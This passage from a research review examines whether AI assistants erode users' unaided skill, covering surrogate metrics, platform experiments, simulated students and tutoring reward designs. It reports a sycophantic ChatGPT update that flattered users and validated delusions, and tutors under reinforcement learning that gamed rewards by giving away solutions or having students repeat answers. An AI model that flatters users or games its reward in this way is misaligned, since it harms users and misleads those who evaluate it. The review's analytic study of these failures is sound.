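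This could help if motivation explained the link between satisfaction and skill, but it could not reveal a loss of practice that didn't affect the measures. Hung and Chen say it is impossible to recover such a direct effect from the two samples, so they have to assume there is none.

The other fault is noise. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, suppose that the treatment works through something nobody observes, such as how hard a user thinks, and that every available measure is a blurred reading of it. Noise makes the predicted effect too small. With $k$ equally noisy measures whose errors are independent, the simplest version of their model recovers this share of the true effect:

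$$\frac{k\,\sigma_S^2}{k\,\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

$\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the hidden quantity and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $\sigma_E^2$ is four times $\sigma_S^2$, one measure recovers 20% of the effect, four measures recover 50%, and 36 recover 90%. Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which keeps the estimate stable by limiting the weights on many overlapping measures.

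A company could easily get 36 measures by asking a language model to label each conversation in 36 ways, but the labels' errors would not be independent. If a student worked through the problem on paper before opening the chat, none of the 36 labels would reflect that work, and adding more labels would not help.

### What online platforms have found

These warnings come mostly from theory, and people who run experiments for a living are less worried. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its 25 authors include staff of Netflix, Meta, Google and Pinterest. The largest platforms each run at least 10,000 A/B tests a year, in which they change the product for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Tests typically last between three days and three months,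 but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The size of an effect is less stable. A notification badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

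They also agreed that the simplest predictor, the short-run version of the outcome itself, is often hard to beat. For example, a platform would predict the effect on daily use in six months from the effect on daily use this week. More elaborate indices are also hard to explain, which makes managers distrust them. Indices built from ordinary user records can also be badly wrong. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods based on such records gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, some with the wrong sign.

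The Netflix figure is less impressive than it looks, because two months is not very long and agreement is easy to achieve if most changes aren't worth launching. If only ten of the 200 had been, a rule that rejected everything would also have been right 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on long-run effects is scarce. Platforms usually stop a test early if the change is obviously bad, so the long tests that exist mostly exclude such changes.

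The known reversals have something in common:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than without the change |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
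| Facebook switched off some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group | After a month, most kinds of activity were up, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, overall activity was lower |

In each case, lower quality got more use at first and less later. The participants expected such reversals in three areas: content quality, aggressive charging in games, and certain pricing experiments. The 0.4% and 0.5% effects are small, but platforms make launch decisions based on effects of that size.

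Replacing practice with quick answers looks more like these changes than like an ordinary redesign, because it gives people something they respond to immediately and takes away something they notice later, if at all.

### Engagement and unaided skill

Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot developers may face a similar prediction problem. But nearly all the outcomes in their examples are engagement or revenue, and there are several reasons to doubt that the reassuring results extend to skill.

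Platforms already log short-run engagement. Measuring short-run unaided skill requires a test without help soon after the conversation, which assistants don't normally give. The success of simple predictors therefore supports giving people short unaided tests, but not using their ratings. Even a short test can mislead if it comes too soon, as it did in the memory experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork reviewed. A test a few days later should be safer and is still much quicker than waiting a year.

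Companies also tend to notice and correct a loss of engagement, but they may miss a loss of skill. People who tire of clickbait use Facebook less, and Facebook eventually sees the decline in its own figures. Someone who can no longer write reports alone has more reason to use an assistant, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. A company could therefore run a two-year experiment in which users lose skill, see use rise throughout, and conclude the change was a success.

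A short-run measure is more likely to mislead when it is used for training than when it is used for launch decisions. Engineers at Netflix design a change for some other reason and then check its effect on a measure. A training algorithm searches for whatever raises the measure, including behaviour that doesn't improve the outcome. One workshop participant described a human version of this problem, which the paper calls "metric gaming". A team might learn from past experiments that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. It could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise seven-day activity but make it a poor guide to activity after 60 days. A measure that was right in 95% of past experiments could be right much less often in training, because the algorithm may find more of the cases where it is wrong.

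Past experiments can at least show how well a short-run measure has predicted long-run outcomes. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and present evidence that both surrogacy and comparability fail there. Their alternative predicts a new change's effect on day 55 from past experiments with a similar pattern of effects over the first 20 days, without making predictions for individual users. They report that it predicts better than comparable index methods.

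No developer seems to have a set of long experiments that ended with unaided tests, so this method can't yet be used for skill. Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Checking an existing index takes far fewer, and the participants thought a platform could learn a great deal from even one or a few. A developer could start with a handful of randomised comparisons, testing users without help after a week and again after a year to see whether early gaps between groups predict later ones.

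### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This behavior is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how short-run measures misled the company.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

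Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, completing the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

The New York Times later investigated the episode. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the update won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update cannot explain all of these crises,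 because it was in use for only a few days. The Star's reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes worrying emails that reached the company's leaders in March, before the update.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That diagnosis is only partly convincing, because return visits, which extend beyond a single conversation, also favoured the flattering version. People also recognised the flattery within two days just by reading the replies, so a reward for single replies could have penalised it. The episode is good evidence against maximising approval and repeat use, but weaker evidence that OpenAI measured outcomes over too short a period.

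Skill loss would be harder to catch, because nobody can see it by reading a few replies and users who don't notice it won't complain. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to expert testers. Those testers could notice that an assistant gives answers too readily, but they couldn't tell how much its users learn over the following months.

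### Simulated users as a second surrogate

Thumbs-up ratings come from real people, but methods like CollabLLM use simulated users. The developer has to use the simulated users' behaviour to predict how real users would behave during the conversation, and then use real users' behaviour to predict their later skill.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out what the first step requires by treating a language model's response as a surrogate for a person's. A developer can learn from human data how to convert one into the other, so the model doesn't have to match people exactly. But the simulated response has to capture the whole effect of the change on people (surrogacy), and the conversion has to stay the same for the new experiment (comparability). Predicting a long-run outcome requires both assumptions at both steps.

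Persson and colleagues at Spotify tried the first step on 417 old headline tests from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that was not. Among real visitors, questions lowered the share who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated the user in CollabLLM's training, predicted a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The two more flexible conversions brought the predicted fall to 0.072 and 0.079 points, about two-thirds of the human effect, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. However, a single click on a headline is much simpler than a long conversation with a tutor.

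A developer can check the conversion on past changes for which it has human results. Clearly wrong predictions mean that surrogacy has failed, but a conversion that predicts those results correctly may still be wrong about a new kind of change, which is where simulation would save the most time. Training makes this worse because it keeps moving the assistant's behaviour away from what the developer last checked with people.

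In the example of faster answers, suppose simulated users rate the new version one point higher, and past data suggest that real ratings move twice as much. The developer then predicts two more points of satisfaction and one more point of skill without asking any real users. The developer is right about satisfaction but wrong about skill by four points. The satisfaction prediction could also fail, because simulated users may put up with hints that would make real students close the window. A tutor that works well in simulation could therefore teach very little in practice.

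*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) describes a safer way to use model predictions by correcting them with a smaller number of true outcomes. Suppose a company randomly gives 100,000 users one of two versions of an assistant, and a model predicts from their conversations that the new version raises later skill by four points. The company also tests 1,000 of these users, chosen at random, without the assistant's help. If the predictions overstate the difference between versions by three points among the tested users, the corrected estimate is one point. The method adjusts how much the estimate relies on the predictions so that, with enough data, it is at least as precise as an estimate from the tested users alone.

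This method avoids the surrogacy assumption because some of the long-run outcomes are measured rather than predicted. The company needs fewer unaided tests for the same precision, but it still has to give them at the delay it cares about, so it has to wait a year to learn about skill after a year.

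## Training on learning gains within one conversation

A developer who can't wait a year could test the user as soon as a conversation ends and use the result as the reward. The reward would still cover only one conversation, but it would depend on what the user can do, not just on how the transcript reads. Training takes many thousands of conversations, so researchers who have tried this tested language models playing students.

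### A retest on the same problem

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor with a method that later papers call TutorRL. The tutor was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the student was another, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose problems that the student could solve between 1% and 60% of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student tried the same problem again several times with the whole conversation in its context. The student's success rate on these attempts was the main part of the reward.

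The easiest way for the tutor to raise that rate is to state the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore had language models judge whether the tutor gave away the solution or failed to guide the student, and subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ if any judge objected:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

Here $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of retests the student gets right, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 0.75, a tutor that states the answer and has a 100% success rate earns 0.25, while one that only gives hints and has a 40% success rate earns 0.40.

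| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Solution given away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |

Without a penalty, training on the retest made the tutor three times as likely to give the solution away. The penalty reversed this, but only for giveaways the judges could recognise. Some tutors trained with a low penalty learned to break a problem into fragments as small as "2+3=?", which left the student nothing to work out. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test on new material, and that they did not test their tutors with real students.

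### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test so that telling the student the answer would no longer help. Their method, EDUARDO, also uses Llama 3.1 8B as the student, but gives it a near-transfer test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 8,671 problems with new numbers or a new story while keeping the solution method. If the conversation is about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the test problem might be to find the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50, so repeating the first answer earns nothing.

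During the test, the software also replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" but leaves the student's messages in place. The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write down something useful.

Finally, the tutor must pass two checks. Another language model reads the conversation and verifies that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not hand over the solution. Naming the method before the student has tried anything counts as handing it over. So does laying out every step and leaving only the arithmetic, even if the tutor phrases it as a question.

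The learning gain compares the student's success rate on the test problem before any conversation, $p_{\text{pre}}$, with its success rate afterwards, $p_{\text{post}}$. Each rate comes from 16 attempts.

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

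$$R = \begin{cases} e\,\Delta & \text{if the tutor passes both gates and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if the tutor passes both gates and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if the tutor fails either gate} \end{cases}$$

The factor $e$ is 1 for a concise tutor and shrinks if the tutor's messages or its private reasoning run too long.

On the problem about 34,034, the student got 3 of 16 attempts right beforehand. Suppose it gets 8 right after the conversation. The gain is then (0.5 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or 0.38, meaning the student made 38% of the possible improvement. A tutor that kept each message within the limit of 150 tokens, and its reasoning within a separate limit, would get the full 0.38. If every message ran to 225 tokens, $e$ would be 0.8 and the reward 0.31. A tutor that handed over the solution would get −0.2 even if the student then got all 16 right.

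### When telling costs nothing

Macina and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using the smallest tutor they trained, which has 4 billion parameters. They measured each version's learning gain in the same way, on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

| Training | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Rated above a human teacher's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
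| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

A separate scoring model produced the last column by comparing the tutor's next message with what a real teacher wrote at the same point. The 13% figure is unreliable because that version of the tutor often used up its allowance on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message.

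The tutor handed over twice as many solutions without the gates as with them, yet the learning gains were practically the same. Macina and colleagues explain that when the tutor's words are hidden, giving away solutions neither raises nor lowers the reward. Training therefore doesn't discourage the habit.

The test at the end of the conversation gave the student a new problem without the tutor, much like the exams in Bastani and colleagues' classes, but it could not distinguish a tutor that usually let the student work from one that usually didn't. This casts doubt on the idea that a good enough test at the end of a conversation will make an assistant teach.

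The simulated student may be the reason. It is a frozen model, meaning its parameters never change, so it can carry only text into the test. A line of working helps it equally whether it worked the line out or copied it from the tutor. A person usually learns more by working something out than by copying it. During development, some tutors exploited this weakness by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the part of the conversation that stayed visible.

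The simulated gain is also a poor way to rank tutors. Macina and colleagues found that the TutorRL tutor revealed the solution in 83% of conversations and still produced a gain of 0.13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed it in 5% and produced a gain of 0.21. They conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts and would appear with almost any tutor.

They trained each version in the table only once, at one model size. The gap between 31% and 61% is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but another training run could produce a different gap.

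### The loss of independent work

The full method changed how the tutor taught. Macina and colleagues used a language model to sort the moves of their largest tutor (27 billion parameters) into 13 kinds. Explaining fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and giving the answer fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Asking guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and asking the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The reward doesn't mention justification, so Macina and colleagues regard this last change as something the tutor discovered. However, the tutor did get a hint from its training instructions, which included the statement that students remember best what they "put into their own words".

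Requests for the student to work independently fell to 0.0%. Good tutors gradually withdraw support as a student improves, partly by asking the student to try the next problem alone. This helps the student on later problems. In this training, each conversation covers only one problem before the test, so Macina and colleagues argue that the request never has time to help.

Of the training results so far, this one bears most directly on whether a conversation-level reward can account for growing independence. The reward measured unaided performance, and the researchers carefully designed it to favour teaching, but the tutor still lost one of the main ways of making a student less dependent on it. As with Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot, training did not reward the tutor for preparing for anything after the cut-off.

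But the training covered only one problem at a time, which is narrower than a whole conversation. A conversation could contain five problems and end with an unaided test on a sixth, and withdrawing support after the third might then raise the reward. Macina and colleagues did not try this, so their explanation is plausible but untested. A developer could also directly reward the tutor for asking students to work independently, just as the gates penalise it for giving away solutions. Neither change would teach a tutor how much support to offer a student who has forgotten half of last month's lessons, which is a problem for tutors that plan across a whole course.

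Some of these improvements may not require training, because a strong model can apparently limit its help quite well when instructed to. On a separate benchmark with a different simulated student, the EDUARDO tutor scored 0.76 out of 1 for avoiding too much help, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.67. When the researchers added the benchmark's criteria to the instructions, Claude rose to 0.97 and the EDUARDO tutor only to 0.86.

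### Stepping in too early

Without such instructions, models tend to help sooner than people do. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, INT-BENCH, in which a small language model works through a problem in writing. A larger model reads the work 50 characters at a time and can wait or send a single message of help. Across 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers, four larger models stepped in 90% of the time, on average after reading 18% of the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the four, interrupted on 98% of the problems that the small model would have solved alone.

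The researchers also put 25 people in the helper's position on 30 of the brain teasers.

| Helper | Stepped in | Share of the work read first | Messages that revealed the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 94% | 24% | 14.2% |
| People | 74% | 74% | 5.4% |

Stepping in early is reasonable if the aim is a correct answer, because the student solved only 14% of the full set of brain teasers alone. The models could also hold back when help was clearly unnecessary. When shown the student's whole attempt and whether it was right, they interrupted fewer than 3% of successful attempts. In an ordinary chat, the assistant doesn't see the user's reasoning as it unfolds, and the user decides when to ask for help. The benchmark is therefore more relevant to assistants that follow someone's work as it happens, such as those in code editors.

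Help raised the student model's accuracy on the original problem by 20 percentage points. On a new problem that needed the same skill, accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, none distinguishable from zero. Teo and colleagues suggest that the help was too specific to the first problem. However, the student did no better after seeing its own earlier attempt with a verdict on it, so this small model may be bad at learning from an example.

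Macina and colleagues' student did improve on new problems, probably because the same steps solved both the old problems and the new ones. In Teo and colleagues' study, the new problems shared only a general skill with the old ones. A reward based on near transfer, meaning improvement on very similar problems, could therefore treat a gain as learning even if it would be no use on a slightly less similar problem.

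### Leaving the choices to the user

Another way to make an assistant hold back is to teach it which parts of a task to leave to the user. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

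Empowerment here means the influence that a person's actions have on what happens later. Ellis and colleagues measure it by how much information the next thing a person types carries about the rest of the program. In simplified notation,

$$I(a; f \mid x) \le H(a \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the program so far, $a$ is what the person types next and $f$ is the text that comes later. The left side is the person's influence. The right side is the entropy of $a$, which measures how hard it is to predict. If a language model can predict the next line almost perfectly, typing that line gives the programmer almost no influence, and the assistant may as well do it.

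To build the training data, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and have a language model calculate the probability of the text after the cut. The assistant learns to produce the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, and the fourth would lower it to 0.37, so the assistant learns to stop after three. This training needs no reward score or user ratings, because the calculation only selects which examples the assistant imitates.

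The inequality implies that predictable text gives a person little influence, but not that unpredictable text gives them much. For example, a variable's name is hard to guess but usually makes no difference to what the program does.

Eighteen programmers tried the Empower assistant and an untrained version of the same model that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens. Fourteen preferred Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of what they accepted from Empower. They had worked alone for 25 minutes before using either assistant but did not work alone afterwards, so the study could not measure a learning gain.

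Influence over a task is different from the skill to do it. Ellis and colleagues use a version of empowerment based on the effect of the person's next action while the assistant is there to do the rest. Someone who makes every important decision about a program but leaves all the code to an assistant could have a great deal of empowerment in this sense and still be unable to write any of the code.

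Text that a language model can easily predict may still be new to a beginner. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned the Trio library partly by getting routine lines wrong and fixing them. An assistant trained with Empower would probably complete many such lines, leaving a beginner with design decisions that they don't yet know enough to make. The same division of work could be close to ideal for an expert.

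A developer could instead define empowerment as what the person could achieve next year without the assistant. That definition would be much closer to skill, but the method would lose its main advantage, which is that it can be applied to finished programs without measuring anyone.

### Whether a model can stand in for a student

The quality of the tutoring rewards depends on how closely the simulated students who take the tests resemble real ones. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real middle-school students in online mathematics lessons. They gave a model the lesson up to some point and checked its next message against the one the student wrote.

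OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a prompt adapted from TutorRL, produced the same kind of message as the real student about 50% of the time. When the student made a mistake, the model made the same one only 2% of the time. A much smaller model trained on real students' messages matched 67% of message types and 7% of mistakes. A perfect score is probably impossible, since a student asked the same question twice might give two different answers. Still, a tutor trained on unrealistic mistakes may not learn to recognise the ones that children make.

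Macina and colleagues let the student model make its own mistakes instead of having it pretend to make them. These mistakes are genuine, but a 12-year-old may make different ones.

A more ambitious solution is to simulate particular people. For *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 60 simulators, each on one person's records in chess, English writing or mathematics. (This is not the Yang whose model has training, routine and novel tasks.) The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when given examples of the player's past moves.

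In 91% of cases, the simulated players who read advice about a bad move switched to the move the advice pointed towards. Yang and colleagues count this as a strength, because a student who ignores advice gives a tutor nothing to learn from. But a language model wrote the advice and a chess engine supplied the better move, so the figure doesn't show how often the real players would have taken the advice.

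The researchers then trained a chess tutor by rewarding advice that improved a simulated player's next move. As before, the simulated player was retested on the same problem with the tutor's advice still visible. They also rewarded the tutor for describing the board accurately and keeping to the intended teaching style. Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

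| Tutor's training | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student, with the extra scores | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The largest improvements are in accuracy and personalisation, which the two extra scores reward. The GPT-5.4 version was trained without those scores, so the better simulator may explain less of the result than the table suggests. The players judged only the advice, and nobody tested whether it made anyone better at chess.

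Even a simulator that made the same mistakes as real students would not change between conversations as people do. Macina and colleagues' test resembles an open-book exam, because the simulated student has a perfect copy of everything it wrote during the lesson, which a person would have to remember. The simulated student also never gets tired, gives up or forms a habit of asking for answers.

Researchers can program some of these changes. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) describes simulators with a long-term memory of earlier lessons. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) adds forgetting, with a decay factor of 0.95 per learning episode. At that rate, a memory that nothing refreshed would keep about 60% of its strength after ten episodes. But the researchers chose the decay factor. A tutor trained on this simulated student would learn to schedule revision for that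 rate of forgetting, and would schedule it too rarely for a person who forgets twice as fast.

Data for setting such numbers are scarce. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

A developer can at least check a simulated student against existing experiments. For example, a simulated student given the lessons from Bastani and colleagues' experiment should do better in practice with the open chatbot and worse on the exam. Macina and colleagues' simulated student might well fail this check, because its gains hardly changed when the tutor gave it twice as many solutions.

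## Objectives that span several sessions

Macina and colleagues' tutor stopped asking students to work alone because its reward counted nothing after the next test. The obvious remedy is to count later sessions too. Researchers have proposed several objectives that do this or seem to. They differ mainly in whether they reward what users can later do alone, users' continued attention to the assistant, or how well the assistant remembers their preferences.

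### Later unaided skill

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible. They had help from a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time. For each question, the software chose one of four kinds of help: none, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The reward for each choice was

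$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person got the current question right, and $d$ is 1 if they later got a question on the same topic right without help. With $\lambda = 0$ the reward counts only assisted performance, and with $\lambda = 1$ it counts only later unaided performance.

The researchers collected data on 142 people who received the four kinds of help more or less at random. They then used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records instead of experimenting on new people, to find the best help for each situation. They did this separately for people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking.

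In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, users of the software trained for immediate accuracy (λ = 0) made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. The software had an unrealistic advantage, though, because it had information about whether the AI's recommendation was wrong and could withhold incorrect ones.

The software trained for learning (λ = 1) did much worse. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy version, but no more than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, learning did not differ significantly between any of the trained versions. Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where Buçinca did this work, presents the method as a possible way to address the loss of expertise, but the gains it reports are in accuracy.

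This is weak evidence against rewarding later skill, because the test was small. The second experiment typically took 14 minutes, and people answered only nine unaided questions at the end. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that none of the four kinds of help taught people much, in which case there was no good one to select, whatever the reward.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, report larger gains in simulated driving. They started from shared control, in which software blends a driver's steering and braking with an expert's. Their version also guides the driver towards situations they are likely to learn from. It estimates the "learnability" of a situation $s$ as the difference that help makes there, and scores each possible path $\tau$ by its average learnability and its task reward $R$:

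$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{no help}], \qquad J(\tau) = w_1\,\bar{\phi}(\tau) + w_2\,R(\tau).$$

Both weights were 0.5. To estimate $\phi$ for parallel parking, the researchers had 17 novices park from eight starting positions, with and without help. In the study itself, the software directed learners towards the starting position where help had made the most difference.

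Thirty people took part in a racing study and another 30 in a parking study. Each study had three groups of ten, and each group practised in a different way. Everyone drove alone before and after practising.

| Task | Compared with ordinary shared control | Compared with practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | About five times the improvement in lap time | Less improvement in lap time, but smoother driving and a path closer to an expert's. Fewer than half the collisions during practice. |
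| Parking | More than seven times the improvement from an unfamiliar angle, but more collisions during practice | Larger average improvement, clearest from the unfamiliar angle. Fewer than 60% as many collisions during practice. |

The ratios make the gains sound larger than they are, since "seven times" can describe a modest gain if the comparison group barely improved. Srivastava and colleagues tested people within about an hour and did not measure retention. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can keep learners fairly safe without losing most of the benefit of practice.

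It is less clear that the formula would work for a chatbot. $\phi$ is the same kind of difference as Trattner's tool-removal cost and does not measure learning, so using it as a guide assumes that people learn most where help matters most. This is plausible for a driver who almost makes a turn. But a strong language model makes the most difference on tasks far beyond the user, such as a research-level proof for someone still learning algebra, who would probably learn very little from the help.

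### A tutor that chooses the next problem

The best long-run evidence comes from a programming course in Taipei. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor the researchers built to choose the difficulty of a student's next Python problem. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, also ran the Turkish experiment with the open chatbot and the guided tutor.

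The tutor keeps a running estimate of how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. In the tutor's model, this number $n_t$ falls with practice towards a floor $c$:

$$n_{t+1} = c + (n_t - c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a_t)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the student's learning speed and $a_t$ is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). A language model counts the student's actual attempts, leaving out trivial resubmissions, and the tutor uses the count to update its estimates. The reward for choosing a problem is

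$$r_t = 1 - 0.25\,|a_t - a_t^*|,$$

where $a_t^*$ is the difficulty that suits the student's current skill. It is easy until the student has covered 40% of the distance to the floor, medium until 60%, hard until 80%, and very hard after that. For a student with a learning speed of 0.2, the ideal sequence is three easy problems, one medium, one hard, and then very hard ones. A student with a speed of 0.5 should move to a medium problem after one easy one, and straight from there to very hard. (In the actual course, everyone had to do at least two problems at each of the three higher levels.)

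The researchers randomly assigned students at ten high schools to this tutor or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give direct answers. After five months, students took a written exam without digital devices. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). The difference was 0.22 for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python.

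Chung and colleagues say that by some estimates this equals six to nine months of schooling. That is hard to take literally for a five-month course, since the conversion comes from general measures of progress at school. But a gain of 0.15 from the order of the exercises alone is worthwhile. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, and the adaptive group seems to have gained by spending more time and effort on them. The trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped, because everyone had it.

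The reward does not include the exam. The tutor planned at most ten problems ahead, within one module of a ten-module course, and the researchers set the 40%, 60% and 80% thresholds by hand, using their own judgement and a pilot study. This fairly short-horizon reward improved unaided performance months later because it was based on a good theory of how people learn and because the tutor tracked each student's skill. From the fourth module on, the tutor also used records from earlier modules to make its first estimate of how fast a student would learn, so it carried information across sessions even though its objective did not extend across them.

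This supports keeping rewards short, but it depends on having the right theory. In a course, experts know roughly which skills come next and every student takes the same exam, but neither is true for a general assistant.

### Continued use

An objective can also account for long-term effects without rewarding the user's skill. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model an assistant that may lose its user's attention by giving too much advice. If a car warns its driver about the walls of their own garage every evening, the driver may ignore its warnings on an unfamiliar road.

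In their model, the user follows the assistant's advice with probability $\theta$, and the advice is always right. Engagement, $\theta$, changes after each decision:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\eta)\,\theta_t & \text{if the advice was unnecessary} \\ \theta_t + \eta\,(1-\theta_t) & \text{if the advice prevented a mistake, or the user made one} \\ \theta_t & \text{if the user was right without advice} \end{cases}$$

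The planner earns a reward only for each correct decision. With $\eta = 0.3$, four unnecessary pieces of advice reduce engagement from 1 to 0.24. Suppose the user then faces an unfamiliar task that they would get right 30% of the time alone. With advice, they now have a 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.3, or 47%, chance of getting it right, compared with 100% if they were still paying full attention. Withholding advice on easy tasks is therefore worthwhile, even though the reward has no penalty for giving it.

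In a simulation of 100 decisions, users made 91% correctly with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. In a broader set of simulations with the same settings, the planner beat constant advice by only three percentage points. Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people.

This assistant sometimes lets users work alone on tasks they have already mastered, but it gives advice on the tasks they haven't. Letting them work alone could be mistaken for concern about their skill, but the model doesn't allow for learning, so a user's chance of success on unfamiliar tasks stays at 30% throughout. If real users could learn from attempting those tasks, the assistant's advice would take away the practice they most needed. Adding more sessions would not fix this, since it would only strengthen the assistant's incentive to keep the user's attention.

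### Remembered preferences

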